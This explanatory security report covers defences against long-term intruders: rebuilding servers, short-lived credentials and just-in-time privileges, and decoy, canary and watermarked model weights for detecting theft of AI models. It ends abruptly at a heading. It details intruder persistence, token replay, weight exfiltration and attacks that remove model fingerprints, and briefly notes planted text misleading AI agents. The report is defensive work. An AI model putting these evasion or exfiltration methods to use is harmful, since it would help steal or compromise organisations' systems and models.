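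BRICKSTORM shows how an intruder can survive a rebuild by staying on machines it does not cover. Yoder and colleagues found that the intruders edited the appliances' startup scripts to restart the backdoor after a reboot. They typically worked through one infected appliance and kept at least two others in reserve, so rebuilding one would only have moved them to another. Even rebuilding every infected appliance might not have removed them if the work was spread over different nights, since they could have reinfected each clean appliance from one that was still compromised. Castro and Liskov's system can safely stagger its rebuilds because its copies do not trust one another, but related machines in an ordinary network often have to be rebuilt together.

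The intruders also reached vCenter, the program administrators use to create and manage VMware's virtual machines. Rebuilding the virtual machines doesn't affect an intruder who controls the system that runs them. In at least two cases, they used vCenter to clone important servers. One log in Yoder and colleagues records the cloning of a domain controller, a server that checks employees' logins. The copy was ready in less than five minutes, and the intruders deleted it 28 minutes after they started. They never switched the clone on, so its security software never ran. In the model's terms, *a* was less than half an hour.

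### When the clean copy is not clean

Every rebuild depends on where the clean copy comes from. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service got into the company's build system. When the system began to compile Orion, a network management program, their malware swapped one source file for a version containing a backdoor, then put the original back. SolarWinds signed the result as genuine and sent it out in updates from March 2020. Fewer than 18,000 customers installed it, and nobody discovered the backdoor until December.

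A customer who rebuilt the Orion server every night from the official software would have reinstalled the backdoor each time. Neither checking the signature nor waiting a month before installing each update would have helped. Frequent rebuilding can make such an attack worse, because a compromised image reaches every server at the next rebuild.

One remedy is to compile the same source code on two separately managed build systems and compare the resulting programs. SolarWinds' stored source code was clean, so an uncompromised second system should have produced a different program and exposed the tampering. This only works if uncompromised systems produce identical programs from the same code, which takes some engineering, and it doesn't help if the intruder has altered the source code itself.

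Defenders also have to keep intruders away from the stored copies they rebuild from. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now target backups and the systems that manage virtual machines, so that victims cannot restore anything. He recommends separating backups from the company's main login system and putting them in storage that does not allow changes. The same precautions make sense for the images and text files from which an organization rebuilds its servers.

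### Stolen credentials and open flaws

An intruder who has copied a valid password does not need malware on the rebuilt machine. The Record reports that the intruders at the US agency used accounts that still existed although nobody there was using them. A second piece of malware, Line Viper, gave them access to the firewall's administrator passwords, certificates and private keys. Cisco therefore advises owners of a compromised device to treat its entire configuration as untrustworthy and to replace all its passwords, certificates and keys. An administrator who reimages the firewall and then restores its saved settings would put the stolen keys back into service.

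The flaw that let the intruder in may also survive the rebuild. An image made before a patch came out still contains the flaw, and a scheduled rebuild from that image removes any patch installed since. Even an up-to-date image is vulnerable to a flaw that has no patch yet.

Staff can be wrong about whether they have fixed a vulnerability. CISA's *Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive on Cisco ASA and Firepower Device Vulnerabilities* states that several organizations believed they had installed the necessary updates but were still running versions below the required minimum. CISA does not say whether intruders got back into any of them. Had these organizations wiped their firewalls and reinstalled the same version, the devices would have been clean but still vulnerable, and an intruder with a ready-made exploit could have returned within minutes.

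### Rebuild intervals and dwell time

Monthly rebuilding would reach an intruder after 15 days on average. That is no faster than organizations already discover intruders overall (a median of 14 days), but about eight times faster than they discover espionage (a median of 122 days). The average BRICKSTORM intrusion lasted 393 days, long enough for 13 monthly rebuilds, but the affected appliances were not being rebuilt.

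These comparisons make rebuilding look better than it is. Mandiant attributes the longer stays largely to intruders who hide in edge devices such as firewalls, which the usual server rebuilds don't reach. Dwell time can also be much longer than the time an intruder needed. A spy who reads a company's mail for 122 days may have copied the most valuable files in the first week.

Criminal groups show how fast the early steps of an intrusion have become. One group often breaks in and passes the access to another. Kutscher reports that the median time before this handover was more than eight hours in 2022, so an hourly rebuild would usually have removed the first group's malware before the second group arrived. By 2025 the median was 22 seconds, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. An hourly rebuild has only a 0.6% chance of falling within a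 given 22-second period.

No published study appears to measure how often routine rebuilding evicts a real APT. The evidence consists of performance tests, calculations like those above and reports of individual intrusions. The reports probably understate how well rebuilding works. When a nightly rebuild deletes a backdoor that nobody had noticed, no one learns that it worked, whereas an implant that survives may eventually become the subject of a government warning. Reports on decoys have the opposite bias, because decoys' failures go unrecorded.

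### What rebuilding costs

A rebuild destroys evidence. CISA told agencies to disconnect compromised ASA firewalls from the network but leave them on, and later warned owners of infected Firepower devices not to unplug them without instructions. Cutting the power erases malware that exists only in memory, along with evidence of what it did. Old disks can also hold evidence. In several BRICKSTORM cases, investigators found the backdoor only in backups because someone had removed it from the live systems.

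Defenders can save a copy of each disk before deleting the server. For 200 servers with 50 gigabytes each, nightly copies kept for 400 days would fill 4,000 terabytes. If only 1% of each disk differs from the standard image, storing just the differences reduces this to about 40 terabytes. Copying memory too is harder, but would preserve traces that never reach the disk.

Rebuilding also takes computing capacity and occasionally fails. If a new server needs five minutes to start while the old one keeps working, hourly replacement requires about 8% more computing power, and replacement every ten minutes requires 50% more. If an organization rebuilds 500 servers a night and one rebuild in a thousand fails, it will have a failure every two days on average. Most will be harmless if the platform tests each new server before using it. Rebuilding weekly would reduce the failures to about one every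 two weeks, but would give an intruder seven times as long on each server before it is replaced.

Rebuilding machines is awkward during a long AI training run. Thousands of processors may work together for months, exchanging results at every step, so removing one machine can stop all the others. Because hardware fails, developers already save the state of the run at intervals, in files called checkpoints. They could rebuild every machine at a checkpoint and then continue. If this took half an hour each night, a 90-day run would lose 45 hours, or about 2% of its time. For a $100 million run, that would cost roughly $2 million, compared with about $300,000 for weekly rebuilds.

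A training checkpoint has to survive the rebuild, and some common file formats for model weights can contain code that runs when a program loads them. An intruder could hide a backdoor in such a file, so a lab would need a format that holds only numbers. The lab could also save money by rebuilding machines when a hardware fault has already stopped the run. The login servers and administrators' workstations around the cluster do no training, so the lab can rebuild them every night without interrupting the run.

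## Do short-lived credentials and privileges stop an intruder?

Short-lived credentials stop an intruder who copies one and tries to use it after it expires. They do little against an intruder who still controls a machine or account that can request new ones, and almost nothing against an intruder who can forge them.

Rebuilding a server does not cancel a password that an intruder has already copied, so the credentials have to be as temporary as the servers.

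### Standing and temporary privileges

A *standing privilege* is a power that an account holds all the time. If an administrator can delete any database at any hour, so can anyone who steals the administrator's login. With *just-in-time access*, the account receives the power only on request, for a particular task and a limited time. An organization has *zero standing privileges* if it grants all powerful rights this way.

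Suppose an administrator needs powerful rights for one two-hour session a week. Just-in-time access grants those rights only for that session, about 1% of the week. An intruder who steals the login at a random moment will almost certainly get only ordinary rights. But an intruder who stays on the administrator's laptop for 122 days, the median for espionage, will be there for about 17 sessions and can act during any of them.

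For an engineer who has to repair a customer database, a request might go as follows:

1. **Identity check.** The engineer signs in to the access system with a password and a security key.
2. **Request.** The engineer asks for access. According to *A Study on the Security Requirements Analysis* (2024), a request includes the resource, the type of work and the length of time.
3. **Approval.** The system checks its rules, and a colleague confirms that the repair is real.
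4. **Issue.** The system creates a token, a short piece of data that names the engineer, the database, the permitted actions and an expiry time. It signs the token with a secret key so that nobody can alter it.
5. **Use.** The engineer's software presents the token with each command, and the database checks the signature, the permissions and the time.
6. **Expiry.** After an hour, the database refuses the token.
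7. **Log entry.** The system records who asked, who approved and what the engineer did, preferably on a separate machine that the engineer cannot alter.

### Credentials for machines

Programs need credentials too, but a nightly backup job cannot touch a security key. Developers have often solved this by putting a permanent key in the program's settings, where an intruder can find it. *Decoupling Identity from Access* (2025) describes an alternative in which a service called a *credential broker* hands out temporary ones:

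1. The platform that starts the job gives it a short-lived certificate as proof of identity, typically using an open standard called SPIFFE. The job also holds a matching private key.
2. The job presents the certificate to the broker, and uses the private key to prove that the certificate belongs to it.
3. The broker checks whether its rules allow this job to read the files it wants.
4. If they do, the broker issues a token for those files only, valid for minutes. Amazon's cloud, for example, has a service that creates such tokens.
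5. The job reads the files, and the broker and the storage service log what happened.
6. The token expires. If the job is still running, it asks for another.

No person approves any of this, so the protection depends on how narrow the rules are.

### Expiry, revocation and binding

Many tokens are *bearer* tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, like cash. Defenders have three ways to make a stolen one useless.

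| Measure | How it works | Theft it defeats | Theft it does not defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The credential stops working at a set time | Someone finds an old copy in a backup, log or code repository | The thief uses it at once, or can renew it |
| Revocation | The issuer cancels the credential early | A theft that somebody has noticed | A theft that nobody has noticed |
| Binding | The credential works only together with a secret key on one device | The thief copies the token and uses it elsewhere | The intruder works from the device itself |

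A service can tell whether a token has expired by reading the time on it, but it needs some other way to find out that a token has been revoked. According to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel on major incidents, Google relies as far as possible on *stateful* tokens, which it records in a database when it issues them. A service that checks the database can refuse a revoked token immediately, but it may have to refuse everyone if the database is down.

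Binding a token to a device is only as strong as the protection of the device's secret key. A thief can copy a key stored in an ordinary file along with the token, but if the key sits in a security chip that never releases it, the thief has to keep working through the victim's device to use the token.

### A 90-day key and a one-hour token

If an organization replaces a key every 90 days and an intruder steals it at a random moment, the key will work for another 45 days on average. A one-hour token stolen the same way will work for another 30 minutes on average, which is 1/2,160 as long.

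How much a short lifetime helps depends on how soon the thief acts. If someone steals a backup and reads it two days later, there is about a 98% chance that the key still works and no chance that the token does. But a token used within a minute of being stolen also has about a 98% chance of working.

At one gigabit per second, a thief can copy about 225 gigabytes in thirty minutes. Copying the one-terabyte file of model weights in the previous section would take at least three one-hour tokens, provided the storage service keeps checking them during the download. One token would easily last long enough to copy smaller secrets, such as passwords and source code.

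An intruder's access can also outlast a token's advertised lifetime. In many systems, a one-hour token comes with a *refresh token*, which a program can exchange for new one-hour tokens without asking the user to sign in again. *Weaponization of Token Theft* (David, 2024) describes attacks on Microsoft 365 in which token theft can, under some conditions, give an intruder access for 90 days.

### Why an intruder can ask for another token

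An intruder who controls a server can make the same requests as the programs on it. The platform confirms the server's identity, the broker's rules allow the job, and the intruder receives a new token each hour. Over the 393 days of an average BRICKSTORM intrusion, that would come to about 9,400 tokens, each with a log entry that looks like normal work.

Short lifetimes therefore work best with rebuilding. Rebuilding removes the intruder's means of renewing credentials, and expiry then disables the tokens they have already copied. An intruder who has lost every foothold can use a copied one-hour token for at most another hour, compared with an average of 45 days for the 90-day key.

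Requiring a colleague to approve each request can also interrupt the renewals, since the intruder has to invent a believable reason every time. This is practical for a few powerful privileges but not for a backup job that runs all night.

### Storm-0558 and the stolen signing key

Microsoft's email service lets in anyone who presents a token with a valid Microsoft signature. In May 2023, a group of China-linked spies that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began forging tokens with a stolen signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the group got into email accounts at 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. The accounts included the US commerce secretary's, and the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

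Short-lived tokens don't protect against an intruder who has the signing key, because the intruder can sign a new token at any time. Binding tokens to devices would not help much either, since the intruder can bind a forged token to their own device. Multifactor login doesn't help because the intruder never logs in.

The stolen key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it open company and government accounts too. Microsoft had also planned to retire the key in March 2021 but postponed this. The company replaced its consumer keys rarely and by hand, and stopped entirely in 2021 after the manual process contributed to a major cloud outage.

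The Board concludes that if Microsoft had kept replacing its keys, this one would not have been valid in 2023. But Microsoft does not know how or when the group obtained the key, and an intruder with continuing access to Microsoft's key storage could have stolen the replacement too. The Board therefore recommends automatic replacement, for example monthly, together with isolated storage for the keys and separate keys for each customer. It also recommends stateful tokens, which address forgery directly because a forged token would not appear in Microsoft's database of issued tokens.

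Two years earlier, in 2021, Storm-0558 had also stolen an ordinary token from an engineer's compromised device and replayed it to enter Microsoft's corporate network. Binding the token to a security chip could have stopped that replay, although the group might still have used the engineer's device itself to get in.

### Salesloft Drift and the stolen refresh tokens

Drift is an AI chat program that companies put on their websites. It saves sales leads to each company's accounts at other services, such as Salesforce, which stores customer records. It connects to these accounts through OAuth, a standard that lets one program use an account at another service without the password. Drift's owner, Salesloft, therefore held access and refresh tokens for many companies.

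Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarizes Mandiant's investigation of the theft. From March 2025, an intruder got into Salesloft's account at GitHub, a service that stores program code, and used *personal access tokens*, a type of GitHub key, to search for secrets. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruder used the customers' tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to export data from Salesforce. The intruder did not have to break into each organization separately. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, according to The Hacker News (2025).

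Larsen and colleagues believe the intruder's main purpose was to collect more credentials. The intruder searched the exported records for passwords and long-term keys to Amazon's cloud, which people sometimes paste into support requests. Short lifetimes help here, because a one-hour token in an old support request would have been worthless.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. This closed that route 12 days after the theft began, but left others open. The intruder had used tokens for Drift's email connection to read a few Google accounts on 9 August. Google confirmed this only on 28 August, and then revoked those tokens. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with their own keys had to cancel those keys themselves. Krebs on Security (2025) notes that Salesloft's first warning asked customers to reconnect Drift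 but did not mention the stolen tokens, so they had little reason to check what the intruder had taken.

### Taking over the build system in 2026

Several attacks in 2026 hit npm, a public library from which developers download JavaScript packages. A project can now publish there without a permanent key, because its build system at GitHub requests a short-lived token for each release. With no stored publishing key to steal, intruders have attacked the build systems.

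On 11 May, an attacker ran code in the build system of TanStack, a group of popular packages. Linsley (2026) explains in *Postmortem* that the attacker took a short-lived token from the build machine's memory and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within six minutes. Nobody had stolen a permanent npm key. Halving the token's lifetime would have made little difference against an attacker this fast.

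In June, an intruder obtained new tokens without having to extract any from memory. According to Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, the intruder took over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account and started release jobs that requested the tokens. The attack affected at least 32 packages. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* points out that the malicious releases passed every check on their origin because they came from Red Hat's build system. The checks do not test whether anyone at Red Hat wanted to publish them.

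Long-lived keys also remain dangerous if they still work alongside short-lived ones or can be used to start a release. VentureBeat reports that in an attack on the package Axios, an old permanent token was still valid, and npm used it instead of the short-lived ones. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack on AsyncAPI in which a badly configured build job exposed a personal access token. The attacker used it to change the source code, and the project's own release system then requested short-lived tokens and published the result. A project that adopts short-lived tokens has to delete its old keys and restrict who can start a release.

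The TanStack attack also compromised two employee devices at OpenAI and exposed credentials from internal code repositories, according to Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages*. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) states that the company found no evidence of access to user data or compromise of its production systems or intellectual property. It still decided to replace the certificates that identify its Mac applications as genuine, and gave users about a month, until 12 June, to update. Replacing a long-lived credential can be slow when many other people's computers rely on it.

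### How large is the effect?

There is little evidence on how much short-lived credentials and privileges reduce successful intrusions. *Security-First Approach to API Pipeline Development with Zero-Trust Architecture* (2026) describes a company whose red team found a flaw in a development system but could not use it to reach the live systems. The company had introduced narrow credentials, network separation and other changes together, and the paper does not measure their separate effects.

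Some incidents that advocates cite are also poor examples. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) blames standing permissions for data exposures at Toyota and the security company Darkbeam. In both cases, a configuration mistake had left data open to the public. Requiring a login would have addressed that problem without temporary privileges.

Revocation has the clearest effects. After Microsoft invalidated the stolen signing key on 24 June 2023, it almost immediately saw Storm-0558 try phishing and other methods against the same mailboxes. The group had evidently lost its easiest way in. But Microsoft revoked the key only after the State Department had noticed the intrusion, so the case provides little evidence of how well expiry works against an undetected intruder.

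Thieves can get around expiry by using stolen tokens quickly, as a criminal campaign from July to September 2026 shows. The Hacker News' *Microsoft 365 Token-Replay Attacks Compromise 97 Accounts at 79 Organizations* (2026) reports figures from the security company Huntress. The attackers used several methods, including fake sign-in pages that passed each victim's password and login code to the real Microsoft page and kept the resulting token. They replayed stolen tokens within minutes. Of more than 200,000 attempts, 497 succeeded, or roughly one in 400. The report does not break down the failures by cause, so it does not show whether expiry prevented any of them.

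To keep their access, the attackers registered 48 fake devices and added their own login apps to victims' accounts, in one case within 51 minutes of hijacking the session. A stolen one-hour token can therefore lead to months of access unless adding a new device or login method requires a fresh identity check. Binding tokens to a device might not have stopped the attacks that used fake sign-in pages, because the attacker's computer performs the login and could have the token bound to itself. A hardware security key does stop these attacks, because it checks the page's address and does not respond to a fake one.

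An organization could measure some of the benefit of expiry by counting the attempts in its logs to use expired tokens from unfamiliar addresses. Each attempt might be an intruder trying a stolen token that no longer works. It would also justify an alarm, much as the use of a planted fake password would.

### What temporary access costs

Requests for temporary privileges can cause approval fatigue. If 50 engineers each make four requests a day, someone has to decide 200 requests. Checking each for three minutes would take ten hours. Reviewers who spend ten seconds on each would finish in about half an hour, but they would probably approve an intruder's request too. Organizations can approve routine, low-risk requests automatically and have people review the few that could do serious harm.

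Administrators usually keep an emergency account with permanent privileges so they can get in and repair the access system if it breaks. This means "zero standing privileges" is rarely literally true. They can make the account safer by splitting its password between two people, storing it offline and raising an alarm at every login.

If the service that issues tokens goes down, work stops as the existing tokens expire. Suppose programs renew each token halfway through its lifetime. With one-hour tokens, the first programs fail 30 minutes into an outage, and all of them have failed after an hour. With 24-hour tokens, nothing fails for 12 hours, but a thief can use a stolen token for much longer. Outages can lead an organization to abandon the defense, as when Microsoft stopped replacing its keys after one. Running several copies of the issuer reduces the risk of an outage, but each copy that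 holds the signing key is another place where an intruder could steal it.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) observes that traditional systems for privileged access expect a human to sign in or an approver to read a ticket. If 50 AI agents each made 240 access requests a day, reviewing all 12,000 at 30 seconds each would take 100 hours of human work every day. Giving the agents permanent rights instead would bring back standing privileges, which an intruder may be able to exploit by misleading the agents with planted text.

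The paper proposes a credential for a single action. The agent states exactly what it wants to change, and the broker issues a credential that works once, for that change only. A thief could do very little with a stolen one. But an intruder who has misled the agent can still have it request any action the rules allow, so people have to decide in advance which actions are too dangerous to approve automatically.

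## Could decoy or canary weights reveal that a model was stolen?

Decoy weights can reveal a theft while it is happening if the thief reads them. A hidden mark in the real weights can reveal it afterward, but only if the owner can examine the stolen model or its answers. A thief who reads only the real weights and then uses the model in private avoids both kinds of detection.

A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it work, so whoever copies them has the model. *Decoy weights* are a fake or inferior model file in a place where a thief would look. *Canary weights* carry a hidden mark or trigger meant to show that someone took them. In practice, these terms cover four designs:

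- a decoy file that raises an alarm when someone reads or copies it
- a file that contacts its owner when someone opens it
- a hidden mark that lets the owner recognize the model later
- a working but inferior model that wastes the thief's effort.

### A file that raises an alarm when someone reads it

In this design, the alarm comes from the storage system, not the file. The lab puts a decoy beside its real weights and turns on logging for it. When any account reads the decoy, the storage system records the account, network address and time, and a rule sends that record to the security team. As with other decoys, any read is suspicious because no employee or program needs the file.

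Reading a small part of a decoy file is enough to set off the alarm. Safetensors, a common format for weights, begins with a list of the model's parts and their sizes, so an intruder can see what a file contains by reading only the beginning. An intruder who inspects several files before choosing one will probably set off the alarm before copying anything.

An intruder who copies files without inspecting them may take the real model first, in which case the alarm sounds too late to prevent the theft. If a folder holds one real model and three decoys that look the same, and the intruder copies them one at a time in random order, the real model is copied first 25% of the time. With nine decoys, that falls to 10%.

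Encryption makes convincing decoys easier to produce. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the US research organization RAND, advises developers to encrypt stored weights. Well-encrypted data looks like random bytes, so a lab can fill a decoy with random bytes and nobody without the key can tell the difference. The lab can also register a key for the decoy with the service that holds its encryption keys, so that any request for that key raises a second alarm.

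Decoys in storage help only against an intruder who is still looking for the weights. A server that answers users' questions normally holds the weights unencrypted in memory, so an intruder who controls it can copy them without searching the storage system. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker in this position.

### What is an early alarm worth?

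The value of an alarm depends on how much longer the thief needs to finish copying the model. The one-terabyte model in the earlier rebuilding example takes about 2.2 hours to copy at 1 gigabit per second. The table shows how much of it a thief would have if copying began when the alarm sounded, depending on how long the lab took to cut the connection.

| Speed | Time for the whole file | Copied after 10 minutes | Copied after 1 hour | Copied after 1 day |
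|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 7.5% | 45% | 100% |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 0.75% | 4.5% | 100% |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 0.075% | 0.45% | 11% |

If nobody reads the alarm over a 62-hour weekend, a thief at the highest speed gets the whole file, but one at the lowest speed gets only about 28% of it. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it, so even a late response could prevent most of the loss from the slower theft.

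A lab can force thieves to use the slower speeds in the table by limiting how fast its servers may send data out. Intruders may then copy the file to another machine inside the network before sending it out. At 100 gigabits per second, a plausible speed between servers in a data center, that first copy takes only 80 seconds. If the data then leaves at 10 megabits per second, the alarm still comes about nine days before the whole model is out, but the security team has to find the second machine because disabling the account that read the decoy would not be enough.

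Thieves can shorten all these times by compressing the model before sending it, as Brown and colleagues show. If a thief hides the weights in a server's ordinary replies, the lab can detect the leak by checking those replies, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025).

### A file that contacts its owner

A storage alarm cannot help if the thief finds the file in an old backup or on a laptop where nobody logs reads. A file that raises the alarm itself could. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* demonstrates one that uses Pickle, a format built into the programming language Python. A Pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding saved data, and those instructions can include running any code. Security engineers usually treat this as a danger, but NVIDIA's engineers used it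 for defense:

1. The defender registers a unique internet name with a monitoring service. NVIDIA used Thinkst, a company that sells decoys.
2. The defender adds code to the model file that looks up this name, and puts the file where authorized users are unlikely to open it.
3. A thief copies the file and loads it.
4. The added code runs silently, and the thief's computer asks DNS, the internet's directory of names, for the address.
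5. The request reaches the monitoring service, which alerts the defender. The model then works normally.

A DNS lookup is a sensible way for a canary file to send an alert, because many networks that block unfamiliar connections still allow lookups. The alert may not identify the thief, since the request often comes from an internet provider's DNS server rather than the computer that loaded the file.

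This design does not work with safer file formats such as safetensors, which hold numbers and a description of them but no code to run. NVIDIA prefers such formats and offers the canary to organizations that still have reasons to use Pickle. In a lab that has switched to safetensors, a single Pickle file would look odd. Recent versions of PyTorch, a popular AI library, also refuse by default to run arbitrary code from a weights file. A careful thief can use a tool that comes with Python to list a Pickle file's instructions without running them, then remove the added code.

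A thief can defeat the canary by staying offline, as with a beaconed document. A state agency has good reason to open stolen files on an isolated machine, if only because they might contain malware. The canary is therefore most likely to catch a careless employee or an opportunistic criminal. NVIDIA describes how an alert might lead to an investigation, but doesn't report any theft that the method caught.

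If defenders kept using Pickle so that canaries would fit in, an intruder could still hide a backdoor in a model file in the way described earlier.

### Marks that identify a stolen model

A *watermark* is a hidden pattern that the owner adds to a model's weights or to how the model responds to certain inputs. If every copy gets a different pattern, the mark can also show which copy leaked, and is then often called a *fingerprint*. Researchers also use that word for some natural features of a model.

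Brown and colleagues tested a watermark that records when and where a copy was made. Their method encodes this information in 128 bits and adds redundancy for correcting errors. It then spreads the bits over randomly chosen weights in one layer, changing each weight slightly in a way that further training is unlikely to undo. Calculating the mark took 0.1 seconds on one processor, so a lab could prepare a different mark for each of 1,000 servers in under two minutes, not counting the time to load and save the models.

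The mark survived *fine-tuning*, which is further training on new data. Fewer than 3% of the stored bits changed, and the researchers still recovered the whole message. But the fine-tuning used only 1.2 million tokens (words or parts of words), which is little for AI training, and the researchers did not test whether someone could deliberately remove the mark.

Other results from 2026 also suggest that marks can survive ordinary changes:

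- **Fine-tuning.** In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most models kept their planted marks after fine-tuning on general instructions or medical conversations.
- **Quantization.** This compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. In *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), between 97% and 100% of a planted mark's bits were still readable after three models had been reduced to 4 bits per weight.
- **Pruning.** This removes some of the weights. The mark in *From Bits to Beliefs* mostly remained readable after the removal of 10% to 40% of them, although random pruning damaged it more than removing the least important weights.

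Some methods need no planted mark. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) describes a way to recognize a model from how it processes inputs. The similarity between each fine-tuned model tested and its original stayed close to 1, the maximum. Two older methods that compare the weights directly were less reliable, and their similarity scores dropped clearly for some models.

None of these tests shows that a mark would survive a determined attempt to remove it. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) designed attacks that completely bypassed the owner's check in all ten recent schemes they tested, while keeping the models useful. The 2026 schemes are newer than these attacks and may do better, but their designers ran most of the tests themselves. An advanced persistent threat that can steal a leading model can probably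 also hire people who know this research.

### Which copy leaked?

Individual marks are most useful when a developer gives the same model to many customers. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) assigns each customer a code, such as eight digits from 0 to 5. The developer trains a small add-on for each possible digit in each position, 48 in all, and merges the eight that spell a customer's code into that customer's copy. These 48 add-ons can produce 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, different codes without further training, though fewer of those codes are usable if the scheme has to resist thieves who work together.

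The mark works in models made of many specialist parts, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. When the developer enters a secret phrase, the add-on for that position steers the text to particular experts, which reveals the digit. With access to the weights, Liu and colleagues identified the right customer in up to 100% of cases. With only the model's probabilities for the next word, they did so in at least 98.8%.

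These results assume that the original, unmarked weights remain secret. That is reasonable when the suspect is a customer, but an intruder inside the developer's network might steal the original. Marking every stored copy would help, but unmarked versions from earlier in training may still exist. *BlackCATT* (2026) raises a similar problem for models that several organizations train together, where a dishonest participant could leak an earlier version that is slightly worse but has less protection.

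Thieves with two copies that differ only in their marks can also weaken both marks by averaging the copies' weights. In *BlackCATT*, ordinary marks identified a single leaker about as well as the paper's improved method, but failed when several participants had combined their copies. Liu and colleagues use codes designed to resist such averaging, up to a number of copies that the developer chooses in advance. An intruder who reaches several servers holding differently marked copies could try averaging them without accomplices.

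### Why a private thief escapes

A mark sends no signal, so the owner has to find the stolen model and test it. Reading the mark tested by Brown and colleagues requires the weights. The method in *EverTracer* (2025) requires the probabilities of possible next words, which many services do not publish. Reading the mark in *From Bits to Beliefs* requires only the model's answers. The owner can get none of these if the thief runs the model on private computers and never shares its output with outsiders.

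The chance that an owner recognizes a stolen model is roughly the chance that the thief exposes it, times the chance that the owner tests it, times the chance that the mark is still readable. Suppose a criminal seller has a 60% chance of exposing the model, the owner has a 50% chance of testing it, and the mark has a 90% chance of surviving. The owner then has a 27% chance of recognizing the model. If the thief is instead a spy agency with a 2% chance of exposing it, the owner's chance falls to 0.9%, and a perfect mark would raise it only to 1%.

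The one well-known case involved a public leak. In early 2024, a model called Miqu appeared online, and users suspected that it came from the French company Mistral. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, chief executive Arthur Mensch said an employee of an early customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked version of an old model. Mensch didn't say whether the watermark had identified the leaker. The company could examine the model only because someone had published it.

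A state might also let its companies build products on a stolen model. The owner could then test those products through their public interfaces, but would have to guard against false matches. If the owner tested 10,000 unrelated models with a method that wrongly flags one in 1,000, about ten would appear to be stolen.

### A working but inferior model

A lab could also plant a working model that is much worse than its best one, hoping that a thief will take it and stop looking. For example, it could fine-tune a free public model to use the lab's internal project names and imitate its style. The lab would lose almost nothing if a thief took this model.

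If the real model is available to the public, the thief can quickly test such a decoy by asking both models the same difficult questions and comparing the answers. A method like the one in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* might also reveal that the decoy is based on a public model, since anyone who has the file can use the method. The deception should last longer if the real model is unreleased, because outsiders don't know how well it should perform.

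Decoys waste a thief's time mostly by giving them more to copy. With three decoys and one real model in random order, a thief copies 1.5 decoys on average before reaching the real one. That takes about 14 days at 10 megabits per second or about 3.3 hours at 1 gigabit per second, plus any time spent on tests. Without an alarm, even a 14-day delay may make no difference to an intruder who can stay for months.

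No published experiment appears to measure how much of an attacker's effort decoy weights waste. The closest figures are for AI agents facing ordinary network decoys. Tracebit (2026) found that one such agent worked for 81 minutes instead of 9 and completed fewer than half as many objectives.

False training instructions could waste far more of a thief's resources than a false file, because the thief might spend weeks of computing on them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), proposes a "canary trap" in which each person or group gets a slightly different training recipe, so that a leaked recipe can be traced to its source. This protects training methods, not weights, and like a watermark it works only if the stolen material is later found.

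### What makes a decoy believable?

A decoy should be about as large as the model it imitates. A model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each takes up one terabyte, so an intruder would probably recognize a two-gigabyte copy as fake. Some file systems can show a large size for a file that occupies almost no disk space, but an intruder who checks the space in use will notice. The decoy should also come with the usual companion files, such as the model's settings and vocabulary.

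**Location.** The decoy should be stored with the lab's real models and follow the same naming rules. NVIDIA's demonstration code names its decoy "super_secret_model", which is clear to readers but would make a careful intruder suspicious.

**Access history.** Servers read real weights whenever they start, so a decoy that nobody has opened for months looks abandoned or fake. The lab could have a program read the decoy regularly and exempt it from the alarm, but this has the same weakness as exempting a vulnerability scanner. Presenting the decoy as an archived model is safer, because nobody would expect it to be in daily use.

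An unencrypted decoy should load and give sensible answers when run, but this matters mainly if the lab wants to waste the thief's time. If the lab only wants to trigger an alarm when someone accesses the file in storage, random bytes disguised as an encrypted model can work just as well, because the alarm goes off before anyone runs the file.

### Storage and upkeep

If storage costs $25 per terabyte per month, ten one-terabyte decoys would cost the lab $3,000 a year to store. An engineer who costs $150 an hour and spends two hours a month renaming decoys, testing the alarms and adding a decoy for each new model would add $3,600 a year. The total of $6,600 is less than 0.01% of the cost of a $100 million training run. The fast storage attached to an AI cluster costs more, but even at ten times the storage price, the total would be $33,600.

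A decoy that is a working but inferior model costs more to prepare. If fine-tuning takes 64 processors one day at $3 per processor-hour, each decoy costs about $4,600 in computing, and the lab needs to replace it whenever it looks out of date.

Canary models take some upkeep, although NVIDIA describes them as needing no maintenance. The file can sit untouched for years, but a decoy named after a three-year-old project will attract few thieves. Staff also have to investigate the alarms. If backup software or a colleague tidying up the storage opens a decoy once a month and each investigation takes four hours, the lab spends 48 hours a year on false alarms.

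### Fake AI servers

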